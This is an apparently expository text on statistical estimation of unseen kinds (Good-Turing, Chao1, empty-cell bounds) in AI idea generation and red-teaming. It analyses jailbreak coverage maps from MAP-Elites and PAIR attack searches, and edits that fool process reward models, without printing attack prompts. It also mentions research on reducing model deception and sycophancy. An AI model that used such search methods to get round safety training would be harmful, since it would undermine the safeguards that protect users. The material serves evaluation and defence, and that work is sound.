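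The *missing mass* is the probability that the next proposal will be of a kind not seen so far. To estimate it, remove one of the 500 proposals at random and pretend that it has only just arrived. It would be new if its cell held no other proposal, which is true of 30 of the 500. Therefore

missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 30 ÷ 500 = 6%.

This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives an exact version, in which the expected share of one-off items in n + 1 draws equals the expected missing mass after n draws.

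Although 40% of the grid's cells are empty, the missing mass, which is the probability that a new proposal would land in an empty cell, is only about 6%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a worst-case bound on the estimate's error that holds for any distribution. With 500 samples, the bound is 23 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual large-sample approximation gives a range of about 3% to 9%.

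The number of kinds seen twice shows how fast the missing mass is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses it to judge whether asking a model the same question again is worthwhile. Each proposal lowers the missing mass by about 2f₂ ÷ n², which is about 0.012 percentage points in the example. At that rate, 100 more proposals would lower it to about 4.8% and fill about five new cells.

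Predictions of how many new kinds a larger sample would contain become less reliable as that sample grows. Eriksson explains that, without extra assumptions, predictions can extend only to about ln n times the original sample size n, or roughly six times for 500 proposals. Predicting further requires an assumption about how quickly the probabilities of rare kinds decrease.

### A minimum for the number of unseen kinds

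*Chao1*, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the smallest number of kinds that are probably still unseen. Imagine a group of rare kinds that each turn up once per 500 proposals on average. In a sample of 500, about 37% of them would not appear, 37% would appear once and 18% would appear twice. The observed counts of 30 and 15 fit this pattern, so about 30 more kinds should be missing. In general,

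unseen kinds ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 900 ÷ 30 = 30.

The result is a minimum because some kinds may be much rarer than the rest. Kinds that turn up once in 50,000 proposals hardly affect f₁ and f₂, and there could be any number of them. The minimum is itself an estimate, so it varies from sample to sample.

The generator therefore seems able to fill at least 30 of the 80 empty cells with the same prompt. It may fill the other 50 even more rarely, or never. Chao1 does not show which cells belong to which group.

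Both estimates depend on the number of cells with only one or two proposals, and labelling errors can easily distort those counts. If a classifier misfiles 5% of the 500 proposals evenly across the grid, about ten of them will land in cells that should be empty. If those ten are among the 30 one-off proposals, removing them lowers the estimated missing mass from 6% to 4% and the Chao1 estimate of unseen kinds from 30 to 13. Having a person read all 30 before using either formula is worthwhile.

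### What an empty cell rules out

The foundation may care about one cell, such as laws against theft of weights. If each sample has probability p of landing in that cell, the chance that 500 independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. So if the cell is empty after 500 samples, the foundation can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.6%. For n samples, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

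This bound works only for a cell chosen before looking at the results. Suppose a generator spreads its output evenly over 100 cells, so each has a probability of 1%. After 500 samples, there is a 48% chance that at least one cell is empty. Someone who applied the 0.6% bound to whichever cell was empty would be wrong almost half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

A bound for many cells has to be wider. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from the standard correction

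bound = ln(M ÷ α) ÷ n,

where M is the number of cells in the grid and α is the accepted chance of error. For 200 cells, 500 samples and α = 5%, the bound is 1.7%. They then tighten it by using the observed counts.

They warn that setting M to the number of empty cells makes the bound unreliable, because the sample itself determined which cells are empty. In the 100-cell example, usually at most two cells are empty. Correcting for one or two cells gives a bound of 0.6% or 0.7%, still below the true 1%.

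*CITE* (2026), a method for deciding when a model's most common answer is reliable, includes a bound that does not require the number of cells. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 100 kinds can have a probability of 1% or more, and the bound uses this kind of limit. It is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ⁿ ÷ u is no greater than α. With 500 proposals and α = 5%, the bound is 1.4%. It holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the foundation can check it after every batch. It does require each proposal to belong to only one kind.

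These bounds add information because the same missing mass could come from one fairly common kind or from hundreds of rare ones. For the 500 proposals, a missing mass of 6% with no unseen kind above 1.4% implies at least five unseen kinds. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) give the example of a police investigation into the 'Ndrangheta, a Mafia-type organisation, around Milan. Investigating further is more worthwhile if the police may have missed a large branch than if only negligible branches remain. Colombi and colleagues also argue that worst-case bounds are too cautious, and they obtain narrower ones by modelling how the probabilities are distributed.

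### Estimates for language models

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many kinds of answers nine language models could produce beyond those already seen. Their method, KnowSum, groups a model's answers into kinds and counts how many kinds appear once, twice and so on. It then uses a smoothed version of the Good-Turing approach to predict how many new kinds would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

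Two of their tasks resemble idea generation: naming an application for language models and inventing a dream job. Each model answered 1,000 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 696 kinds of application, out of an estimated 3,013. Mistral 7B named fewer kinds, 658, but had a higher estimated total, 3,155. On both tasks, most models produced about 23% of their estimated total.

The totals are much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues checked their predictions on held-out answers only up to three times the observed sample, and only for theorems and diseases. Eriksson's rule implies that 1,000 answers can support predictions up to about seven times the sample, far short of 100 times. The formula is also sensitive to the number of kinds seen only a few times. At the lowest of its three settings, each kind seen once adds about 6 to the estimate, each kind seen twice subtracts 14, and each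 kind seen three times adds 19. The 23% may reflect the procedure more than the models, because it was nearly the same for models that named from 131 to 770 kinds of dream job.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use much smaller samples, typically ten answers to one question. Answers with many different meanings suggest that the model is unsure. The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings it could give, including those not yet seen. Their starting formula is

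total kinds = kinds seen ÷ (1 − missing mass).

For the 500 proposals, this gives 120 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 128, or eight unseen kinds, compared with Chao1's 30. The formula assumes that unseen kinds are about as probable as the average seen kind, but they are usually rarer. It also fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated missing mass is then 100%. In that case the researchers instead measure how similar the answers are.

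They then used the estimated number of meanings to correct the entropy calculated from ten answers. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the correction brought the entropy closer to a reference value calculated from 100 answers. The entropy of ideas on a grid is also too low on average when the sample is small, because some kinds have not yet appeared.

*Blind-spot mass* extends the missing mass to include kinds that have appeared too rarely to provide reliable evidence. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define it as the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They tested it on wearable sensor data and on 275 hospital admissions, and in both, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. This figure depends on how finely they divided the data into states.

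Pal and colleagues used observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to every unseen state. For the 500 proposals, observed frequencies would put 6% of the probability in cells with fewer than two proposals. Good-Turing puts 12% there, with 6% in empty cells and 2 × 15 ÷ 500 = 6% in cells with one proposal. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses the measure to audit AI agents, applying it to a log of company purchases to find situations with few recorded examples.

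Spangher, Ho and colleagues (October 2026) used Chao's approach in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had not yet found. They collected fragments using three methods and note that the estimate covers only what those methods could still produce. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) includes the same caveat about its estimate of how many unique ideas a prompting technique can yield.

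### Why a grid search breaks the assumptions

These estimates assume independent samples from a fixed generator, meaning that the model, prompt and settings stay the same and no sample influences another. The prompt can still add a random persona each time, because the random choice is part of the generator. The 4,000 research ideas per topic that Si and colleagues collected were not independent, because their prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas.

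Ideas that a model writes in one list are not independent. Eriksson compares such lists to packs of trading cards, which are independent of each other even though the cards within each pack are not. If a model writes 500 proposals as 50 lists of ten, the sample size for the one-cell bound is therefore 50. An empty cell then shows only that fewer than about 6% of lists would contain that kind of idea.

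A MAP-Elites search builds each new item from a stored one, so filling one cell can make neighbouring cells easier to reach. A single find can even make a whole region reachable that could not be predicted from earlier samples. The final archive is also useless for these formulas because it keeps only one elite per cell. Every kind would appear exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next item is of an unseen kind would be 100%.

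Software testers face the same difficulty with *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults in other software. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and make altered copies of them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the code as a species. The missing mass is then the probability that the next input will follow a path not yet seen.

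Böhme tested the estimates with AFL, a fuzzer that adapts in this way, in a total of 8.2 months of runs on six programs. The errors were reasonably small and shrank as the fuzzer generated more inputs, so dependence between samples does not always make the estimates inaccurate. However, a fuzzer can try far more inputs than most language model searches can, so the result may not hold for a search of a few thousand ideas.

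Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, doubt that the independence assumption is reasonable for real programs. Nobody knows how much of a large program a fuzzer can reach, so estimates are hard to check. They plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs for which the answer is known. For real programs, they propose counting results in blocks of 60 minutes instead of 15 to see whether the estimate changes. A similar check for ideas would repeat the estimate with the samples grouped into batches of different sizes.

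Even an accurate estimate applies only to the method that produced the samples. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker finds a weakness the tester missed, if the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. In the AutoPI attacks, for example, the version that kept rewriting one attack would have had an estimated missing mass near zero by the end, although other techniques still worked against the same target.

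To estimate how many kinds a grid search has missed, you can repeat the whole search from independent starts and treat each run as one sample. The January bounds from Colombi and colleagues suit this design because they allow one sample to contain several kinds. But each search takes a lot of compute, and 20 searches give only weak evidence. If all 20 left a chosen cell empty, up to 14% of further searches might still fill it. Drawing a separate sample of ideas from an ordinary prompt takes less compute, but it measures the generator's default output instead of the search.

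### When to stop sampling

A common rule is to stop sampling when the estimated missing mass falls below 1%. Colombi and colleagues simulated this rule with 1,500 species and counted a run as a failure if it stopped before finding every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. When there was no long tail of rare species, the rule usually stopped sampling too early, and in one case it missed about 10% of the species it was meant to find. But if labelling errors cause 1% of labels to create a false new kind, one-off kinds keep appearing and sampling never stops.

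It is safer to set a limit on how probable an unseen kind could be. Before sampling, the foundation decides how rare a kind it is willing to miss, then collects enough proposals to bring the bound down to that level. This table gives approximate figures for 95% confidence:

| What the bound covers | Bound after 500 ideas | Ideas needed for 1% | Ideas needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell chosen in advance | 0.6% | 300 | 3,000 |
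| Three cells chosen in advance | 0.8% | 410 | 4,100 |
| All cells in a 200-cell grid | 1.7% | 830 | 8,300 |
| All kinds, however many exist | 1.4% | 760 | 9,900 |

When each idea belongs to only one cell, the last two rows are both valid for the 200-cell grid, so the foundation can use the smaller number. It could collect 760 proposals and then use the Good-Turing estimate to decide whether to pay for more.

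This rule covers only the kinds that the classifier can tell apart. If the classifier puts compulsory insurance and security standards in the same cell, a proposal for standards fills that cell, and further sampling will never show that insurance is missing. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, says that deciding what counts as a species is a crucial step.

A rare kind can also be important. A type of attack that makes up 0.1% of attempts would occur about 1,000 times in a million attempts. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the consequences of failure, and in their wearable-sensor example a fall counts five times as much as walking. Evaluators can weight the named cells of a grid, but not kinds that nobody has thought of. The foundation could choose the three cells that matter most before sampling and apply the 0.1% limit only to them,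 which would take about 4,100 proposals instead of the 8,300 needed for the whole grid.

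## Finding out why a cell is empty

Sampling statistics can put an upper bound on how often a generator fills a cell, but they don't explain why the cell is empty. Ecologists have the same problem when they count insects on a plant and find none. *What does a zero mean?* (Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues, 2019) sorts such zeros into three groups. A false zero comes from an error, such as mistaking an insect for a seed or visiting in the wrong season. A structural zero comes from the ecology, for example when the insect prefers another plant. A random zero comes from chance, when there are too few insects to occupy every suitable plant.

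How to classify a zero can depend on the question. Suppose an insect is absent from a plant because the plant is not a host for it. That absence is a finding in a study of whether the insect uses the plant, but may be a design error in a study of something else. Similarly, if a model writes a kind of idea only on request, the empty cell is a real gap in its default output but not in what it can write.

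### Six explanations and a test for each

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No sensible item fits the cell | Try to write one by hand | Several people who know the field fail |
| The classifier puts such items elsewhere | Give it known examples | It files them in other cells |
| A refusal or a filter removed them | Read the rejected items | Some of them belong in the cell |
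| The sample was too small | Draw more with the same settings | A few items appear |
| The generator rarely writes them by default | Ask for one directly, or use another model | Items appear readily |
| The search cannot get there from its stored items | Change the starting items or the way the search varies them | The search fills the cell |

Writing an example by hand is a good first step because a researcher can reuse it in three of the other tests, by giving it to the classifier, running it through the filters and adding it to the search's starting items. One person's failure to write an example is weak evidence that the cell is impossible, since that person may share the generator's blind spot. A single human-written item from that cell in the reference set shows that people can fill it.

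The classifier should be tested before any further sampling, because a classifier that misfiles these items will also misfile them in a larger sample. One planted example is too few, since a classifier that recognises only half of such items would still get it right half the time. With ten examples, it would get them all right only about once in 1,000 attempts. The examples should also vary in wording and avoid naming the category, since generated items may not name it.

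Most archives keep no record of rejected items, so the search has to log them and the reason for each rejection from the start. The generator may refuse to write an item, a similarity filter may discard it as a near-copy, or a quality cut-off may drop it. Samvelyan and colleagues' similarity filter rejected about a quarter of all rewrites, which is enough to empty a thinly filled cell. Ecologists also rely on indirect evidence. Blasco-Moreno and colleagues recommend recording damage to the plant when insects may have left before a survey.

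More sampling shows how often the generator writes items in the cell, but not whether it can readily write them on request. If 1,000 more samples put two items in the cell, the first sample was too small to show them, and the generator also rarely writes them. A direct request that names the cell then tests this ability, provided that a classifier or a person checks the result. If the request fails, trying it on a second model can show whether the limit is specific to the first.

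The last explanation applies only to searches that build new items from stored ones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in their experiment with small neural networks. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across the map. But over many generations, lineages followed long paths through different regions. A search may therefore need to fill intermediate cells before it can reach a distant one, and if it fails to fill them, a whole region can stay empty.

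To test for a break, a researcher can place an item in a cell next to the empty one and run the search again. If the cell stays empty, the prompt for making variations may be the cause. Asking for "a variation" of a training proposal will often produce another training proposal, while asking the model to keep the problem and change the method would move the search to other cells.

### Cells without attacks and cells where attacks failed

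The reports by He and colleagues separate cells where nobody tried an attack from cells where every attempt failed, and a red team should do the same. This requires recording how many attacks the generator wrote for each cell, how many reached the target and how many succeeded. Suppose one cell has no attacks, a second has 50 that a filter discarded, and a third has 50 that the target refused. Only the third provides evidence about the target, and that evidence is limited because 50 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.

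### Three targets on the same grid

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps attacks on three target models using a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis is how indirect the request is, from plain to metaphorical, and the other is how much authority the prompt claims. Two judge models rate the outcome for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating becomes the attack's quality score, from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 count as harmful.

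Each MAP-Elites search started from 100 prompts and made 15,000 variations. The researchers gave the same budget to PAIR, a rival method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, and sorted its attacks into the same grid:

| Target | Method | Cells filled, out of 625 | Cells above the harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MAP-Elites | 394 (63.0%) | 370 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 384 (61.4%) | 291 |
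| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 227 (36.3%) | 146 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 395 (63.2%) | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 452 (72.3%) | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 366 (58.6%) | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, MAP-Elites filled 227 cells and left 398 empty. Munshi and colleagues write that large parts of the grid "resist MAP-Elites' mutation strategies", meaning its ways of varying a prompt. Many of these cells could be filled, however. PAIR filled 395 cells, so it must have filled at least 395 − 227 = 168 that MAP-Elites had missed. At most 230 cells stayed empty under both methods.

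A small budget does not explain those 168 cells, because PAIR had the same number of queries. MAP-Elites' coverage had also levelled off early in the run, so a longer search would probably have added little. The remaining possible causes are the starting prompts, the way the search varied them, and anything that removed prompts after the search generated them.

PAIR reached more cells than MAP-Elites but found harmful responses in only half as many. Only 73 of PAIR's cells passed the threshold, so in at least 95 of the 168 cells that PAIR reached and MAP-Elites did not, PAIR's attacks fell short of it. MAP-Elites therefore missed many kinds of attack that PAIR could write, but PAIR's attacks in most of those cells did not reveal a weakness in the target.

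### Whether the axes describe the prompt or the response

According to the main text of *Manifold of Failure*, a language model scores the prompt on both axes, but according to the caption of the system diagram, the judge determines the position from the target's response. An empty cell could therefore mean that no prompt received those scores or that no response was placed there, depending on which description is correct.

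If the position depends on the prompt, an attack belongs in the same cell whatever the target, apart from small scoring differences. The prompts that filled 452 cells on GPT-5-Mini would then fill the same cells on GPT-OSS-20B. MAP-Elites filled 227 cells on GPT-OSS-20B, so at least 452 − 227 = 225 of the cells it left empty would be reachable, and they would be empty more because of the search than because of the target.

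If the position depends on the response, a cell may be empty because no prompt makes GPT-OSS-20B give a response that belongs there. The figure of 168 would still hold because PAIR attacked GPT-OSS-20B itself, but the figure of 225 would not, because GPT-5-Mini may respond differently to the same prompts.

The first reading seems more likely, because both axes describe features of a request and the paper's settings list GPT-5-Mini as the model that scores positions, separately from the two judges. But then it is unclear why coverage differed so much between targets. In ordinary MAP-Elites, an empty cell accepts any item, so a target that refuses an attack should not keep the cell empty.

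The "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05 in the list of settings may explain some of the empty cells. If it means that an attack needs a score of at least 0.05 to enter an empty cell, the search would have discarded attacks that the target refused completely. Some cells that seemed hard to fill would then be empty because the target resisted the attacks tried there. This explanation fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which had the lowest coverage and the widest range of scores, with some close to zero. However, the researchers also write that an attack's score does not affect whether it fills a cell. With a log of every prompt and its position, we could check whether the search discarded attacks in those cells.

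Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Munshi and colleagues ran the search three times on each of five other targets, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries. The standard deviation of coverage between runs was below 1 percentage point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 13 points for Mistral Large 3 and 15 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating the search is therefore a sensible first check.

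The scoring model could also leave cells empty, because a language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 may tend to give round ones. If it scored only in steps of 0.05, it would use 21 values and miss four of the 25 bins on each axis, leaving 184 of the 625 cells empty whatever the prompts were. MAP-Elites filled 452 cells on GPT-5-Mini, more than the 441 that such scores could reach, so the scoring model must have used other values too. Frequent rounding could still make some cells very hard to fill, and a list of the scores from a few hundred prompts would show whether the model often rounds.

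### What the GPT-5-Mini map covers

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage of the three targets and no cell above the harm threshold. The researchers call this the ideal outcome for safety. The result is good evidence of safety in the 452 cells where the search stored an attack, but not in the 173 where it stored none. The paper's heat maps use white for safe responses, while another set of maps uses white for unexplored cells and green for safe ones, so it is easy to confuse safe cells with unexplored ones.

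The result also depends heavily on the threshold. The elites on GPT-5-Mini had an average score of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50, so more than 320 of them must have scored above 0.4. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would increase the share of cells counted as harmful from none to more than half the grid.

The scoring formula may partly explain the ceiling at 0.50. The settings give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and to their probabilities, so the combined score would stop at 0.5 if the votes stayed at zero while the probabilities approached 1. Munshi and colleagues call human checking of the judges an important next step, and a few dozen responses from these cells would be a good place to start.

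### Whether a real gap matters

Even a real gap may not be worth filling, because a generator may leave out a kind of idea that rarely works. The bony robots in Mouret and Clune's experiment were slower at almost every size. Terwiesch and colleagues found that shoppers were less interested in the student products that were furthest from GPT-4's ideas. But in the blinded review by Zhong and colleagues, the human research ideas that models had missed scored about as well as those the models had matched.

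A cell of poor ideas can still help a search, because a useless design in one cell can be the ancestor of a good one elsewhere. Mouret and Clune argue that the long lineages in their experiment provided stepping stones to good solutions that a search confined to one region might never have found. Someone who only reads a finished list of ideas does not get this benefit.

An Anthropic project offers some evidence on whether human ideas improve an AI system's research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for training methods to reduce problems such as deception. Each agent proposes a method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, receives the model's scores on safety tests and tries again.

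The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs scored similarly. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to choose their starting point, at least for problems that existing tests can measure.

This does not show that human ideas are useless or that gaps are harmless. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that all the agents read the same research literature before starting, so even the runs without a human starting idea drew on human work. No one picked the 30 human ideas to cover what the agents had missed. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism. On the two problems where the team reports both scores, AI judges rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods (36 against 39, and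 41 against 42, out of 100). Many of the human ideas may therefore have started the agents in cells they would have filled anyway.

The agents could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. In a separate test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, some teams of five agents started from five different human ideas and others shared one. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured their entropy, which would be 3 bits if all eight were equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both ended near 0.4 bits. Starting with varied ideas did not help, but the variety did not last long enough to test the effect of sustained exploration.

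An earlier experiment from the same research programme had a different result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared a team of nine agents, each given a separate research direction, with a team of nine given none. Both teams worked on how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents with separate directions improved faster, reached a higher final score and kept trying different kinds of method, while the others soon concentrated on a few. The experiment had only one team of each type, so the advantage could be luck.

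The August work also includes an experiment that comes close to creating a gap on purpose. Agents tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and the researchers restricted some of them to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The restricted agents' best methods closed 4.5% to 6.0% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 26.4% when agents could use any kind of training, so the restriction eliminated more than three-quarters of the improvement. Each condition had a single run, and the excluded kinds of training included one that the researchers knew to be effective, so the loss from a typical gap could be much smaller.

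Even the unrestricted agents kept to a narrow range. Anthropic's summary of the work notes that 98% of the sycophancy methods used one published technique. To push the agents away from familiar methods, the team ran another search that accepted only proposals an AI judge found surprising. In simulated conversations with the trained models, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These results don't show whether unusual methods are better or worse in general.

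The value of a missing kind should therefore be measured case by case. Someone can fill the cell with several items, mix them with items from other cells, and have people rate them all without knowing which cell each came from. The best items matter as well as the average, because a foundation may need only one good proposal. Attacks can be tested by trying several on the target, since a single success reveals a weakness even if most attacks of that kind fail.

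### A missing law against theft

None of the 500 proposals in the foundation's sample was a law against theft of weights, although such laws made up 5% of the human reference set. The results below are invented to show how the tests work together.

A staff member first writes by hand a law requiring companies to store weights on computers that meet a security standard. This takes her 20 minutes, and the reference set contains other examples, so the cell can clearly be filled.

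She then removes the titles from ten laws in the reference set, mixes the laws with other proposals, and gives them all to the classifier. It places eight of the laws correctly and puts two in the cell for theft and monitoring. The generator's sample has nothing in that cell, so no laws were misfiled there. If the generator had written three laws against theft, a classifier with this error rate would have misfiled all three less than 1% of the time.

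The log contains 40 rejected outputs: 33 near-copies and seven unfinished proposals. She reads them all and finds no proposed law against theft among them, so neither the filter nor a refusal explains the gap.

Next, she draws 1,500 more proposals with the same prompt, and one is a law against theft. At the human rate, about 75 would be. The generator can reach the cell with an ordinary prompt, but does so only about once in 2,000 proposals. At that rate, a sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none. The cell is still a coverage gap because the generator proposes laws against theft far less often than people do.

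She asks the generator 20 times for a law against theft, and 18 of the proposals fit. A second model, given the ordinary prompt, writes 11 such laws in a sample of 500, or 2.2%. The generator can therefore write laws against theft but rarely does by default. The second model also writes few of them, though more than the generator does.

A 2,000-step MAP-Elites search had also left the cell empty. Its starting proposals all involved training or monitoring, and variations nearly always kept their parent's method. When she adds a law against misuse to the starting proposals, the search changes the problem from misuse to theft and fills the cell within 130 steps.

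Finally, three reviewers rate ten of the new laws mixed with 40 proposals from other cells, without knowing where they came from. The laws average 5.6 out of 10 and the other proposals 5.9, but two of the laws are among the five highest-rated proposals. The foundation asks two legal researchers to develop them.

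## What a coverage figure can and cannot support

Filling the cell for laws against theft gives the foundation's nine-cell grid five full cells instead of four and raises coverage from 44% to 56%. This does not show that the risk of having missed something important has fallen by a similar amount. Red teams can make the same kind of mistake when they fix the weaknesses in most cells of an attack grid and then call the target mostly safe.

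*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) works out what coverage figures can prove. A process reward model is an AI system that scores each step of a written solution, for example to a maths problem. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or train other models.

Each attack in their experiments edits a correct solution so that the final answer is wrong. It succeeds if the edited solution gets a higher overall score than the original. Its severity is the increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes.

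### Three kinds of coverage

With M cells in the grid, Shihab and Afrin define

visitation coverage = cells where the search tried at least one attack ÷ M,

exploit coverage = cells where at least one attack succeeded ÷ M,

robustness coverage = cells with a proven limit on severity after repair ÷ M.

Here, repair means training the reward model to stop favouring the attacks. Studies of ideas usually report visitation coverage, while the red-team studies described earlier mix visitation and exploit coverage.

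Exploit coverage depends heavily on what counts as a success. On the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 44 attacks succeeded and fell into 10 of the 25 cells, so exploit coverage was 40%. A model from the RLHFlow project had 100% exploit coverage, but its largest score increase was only 0.005, compared with 0.294 on the Qwen model. If a success required an increase of at least 0.01, the RLHFlow model's exploit coverage would be zero.

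A coverage figure of zero can also come from a broken experiment. When the researchers tried a third model, their program could not read its scores and recorded them all as zero. Exploit coverage was therefore 0%, as it would be for a perfectly robust model. The researchers excluded this result.

Robustness coverage is much harder to establish. The strongest attack found in a cell gives only a lower bound on the cell's severity, because the search may have missed a stronger one. On a set of harder maths problems, 41 attacks succeeded against the Qwen model before repair and none did in a new search afterwards. This result is encouraging, but it does not prove an upper limit on severity for any cell. Shihab and Afrin had no such proof for any real model, so their theorems about robustness coverage are conditional on having one.

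### The average cell and the worst cell

Suppose a team has repaired a share ρ of the cells and proved that severity in them is now at most ε. Write U for the worst severity in the other cells before the repair. Training against some attacks can make others stronger, so write ζ for the largest increase it causes in the unrepaired cells. Then

average severity over all cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ),

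share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ.

If the team has repaired 90% of the cells, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.8 and ζ = 0.05, the average severity is at most 0.018 + 0.085 = 0.103, and at most 10% of the cells have a severity above 0.02. If the team does not know U and ζ, it can replace their sum with 1, because severity can never exceed 1. The average is then at most 0.118.

This average treats all cells as equally important. If some kinds of attack are more common, the team can weight each cell by how often it expects that kind. The average is of little use if an attacker can look for the weakest cell.

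For the weakest cell, the limit is

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ,

which is 0.85 in the example. The share of repaired cells, ρ, does not appear in this formula. One might expect that repairing 99% of the cells would leave only 1% of the worst severity, but a simple case disproves this. If 100 cells all have severity 1 and the team repairs 99 of them perfectly, the worst severity is still 1.

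Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with a grid of 576 cells whose severities they had made up, with a few high peaks and many low values. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a program then reduced the severity of every filled cell to 0.017. The last column shows what the worst severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage:

| Evaluations | Cells filled and repaired | Worst remaining severity | Severity if proportional |
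|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search filled about 155 more cells without reaching the worst remaining one. At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most 0.04, but one of the about 23 unfilled cells still had a severity of 0.62 of the original maximum. At 99.8%, one cell was left, with a severity of 0.15. Because the program overwrote the severities directly, the test checks the arithmetic but does not show how well training would repair a real model.

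The real repair also reduced average severity more than worst-case severity. The researchers trained the Qwen model on attacks found on 53 problems, then attacked it again on 54 others. Across three training runs, average severity fell by 57% to 72%, while worst-case severity fell by 36% to 47%, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

The same arithmetic applies to ideas if we replace severity with the value of a missing kind of idea. At 96% coverage, at most 4% of the listed kinds are missing, so the average loss per cell is small. But the coverage figure cannot rule out that one of the missing kinds is the most valuable on the grid, which matters to a foundation looking for one excellent proposal.

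### What a worst-case guarantee would need

To limit the worst case, a team needs a way to measure the distance between any two attacks and a limit on how fast severity can change with that distance. This limit, L, is called the *Lipschitz constant*. The team also needs the *covering radius*, r, which is the distance from the most isolated possible attack to the nearest one it has tested. If every tested attack has a severity of at most ε after repair, then

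worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the worst severity is at most 0.12. Testing more attacks improves this guarantee only if it reduces r, so 50 well-spread attacks can give a stronger guarantee than 1,000 similar ones.

Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their 25 cells. They measured the distance between two cells by adding one unit if the cells held different kinds of edit and up to one more unit for a difference in size. The formula gave 0.48 whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as tested, because some cell was always a full unit away from the nearest tested one. It gave 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

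They stress that neither figure is a guarantee. Their value of L, 0.46, was the largest rate of change they observed, so the true maximum could be higher. They also measured distances between cells rather than between complete attacks, so two different edits in the same cell are at distance zero. If those edits differ in severity, no value of L is large enough.

A better distance for text is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) counted up to 85,686 texts within one edit of a single news item. They calculate L directly for small text classifiers, which avoids testing each text. Their most accurate news-topic classifier was right on 74.8% of items. They could guarantee that it would stay right after any single edit for 38.8% of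 items, and after any two edits for 13.9%.

Their method does not cover transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that a standard part of transformers has no finite L that holds for all inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, still describes the work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues as a first step.

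Guarantees can also be much too cautious. *WARP* (2026) guarantees that a small transformer's classification of a text will stay the same within a certain distance, measured by changes to the numbers inside the network rather than by edits to the text. In tests, the classification first changed at 25 to 400 times that distance.

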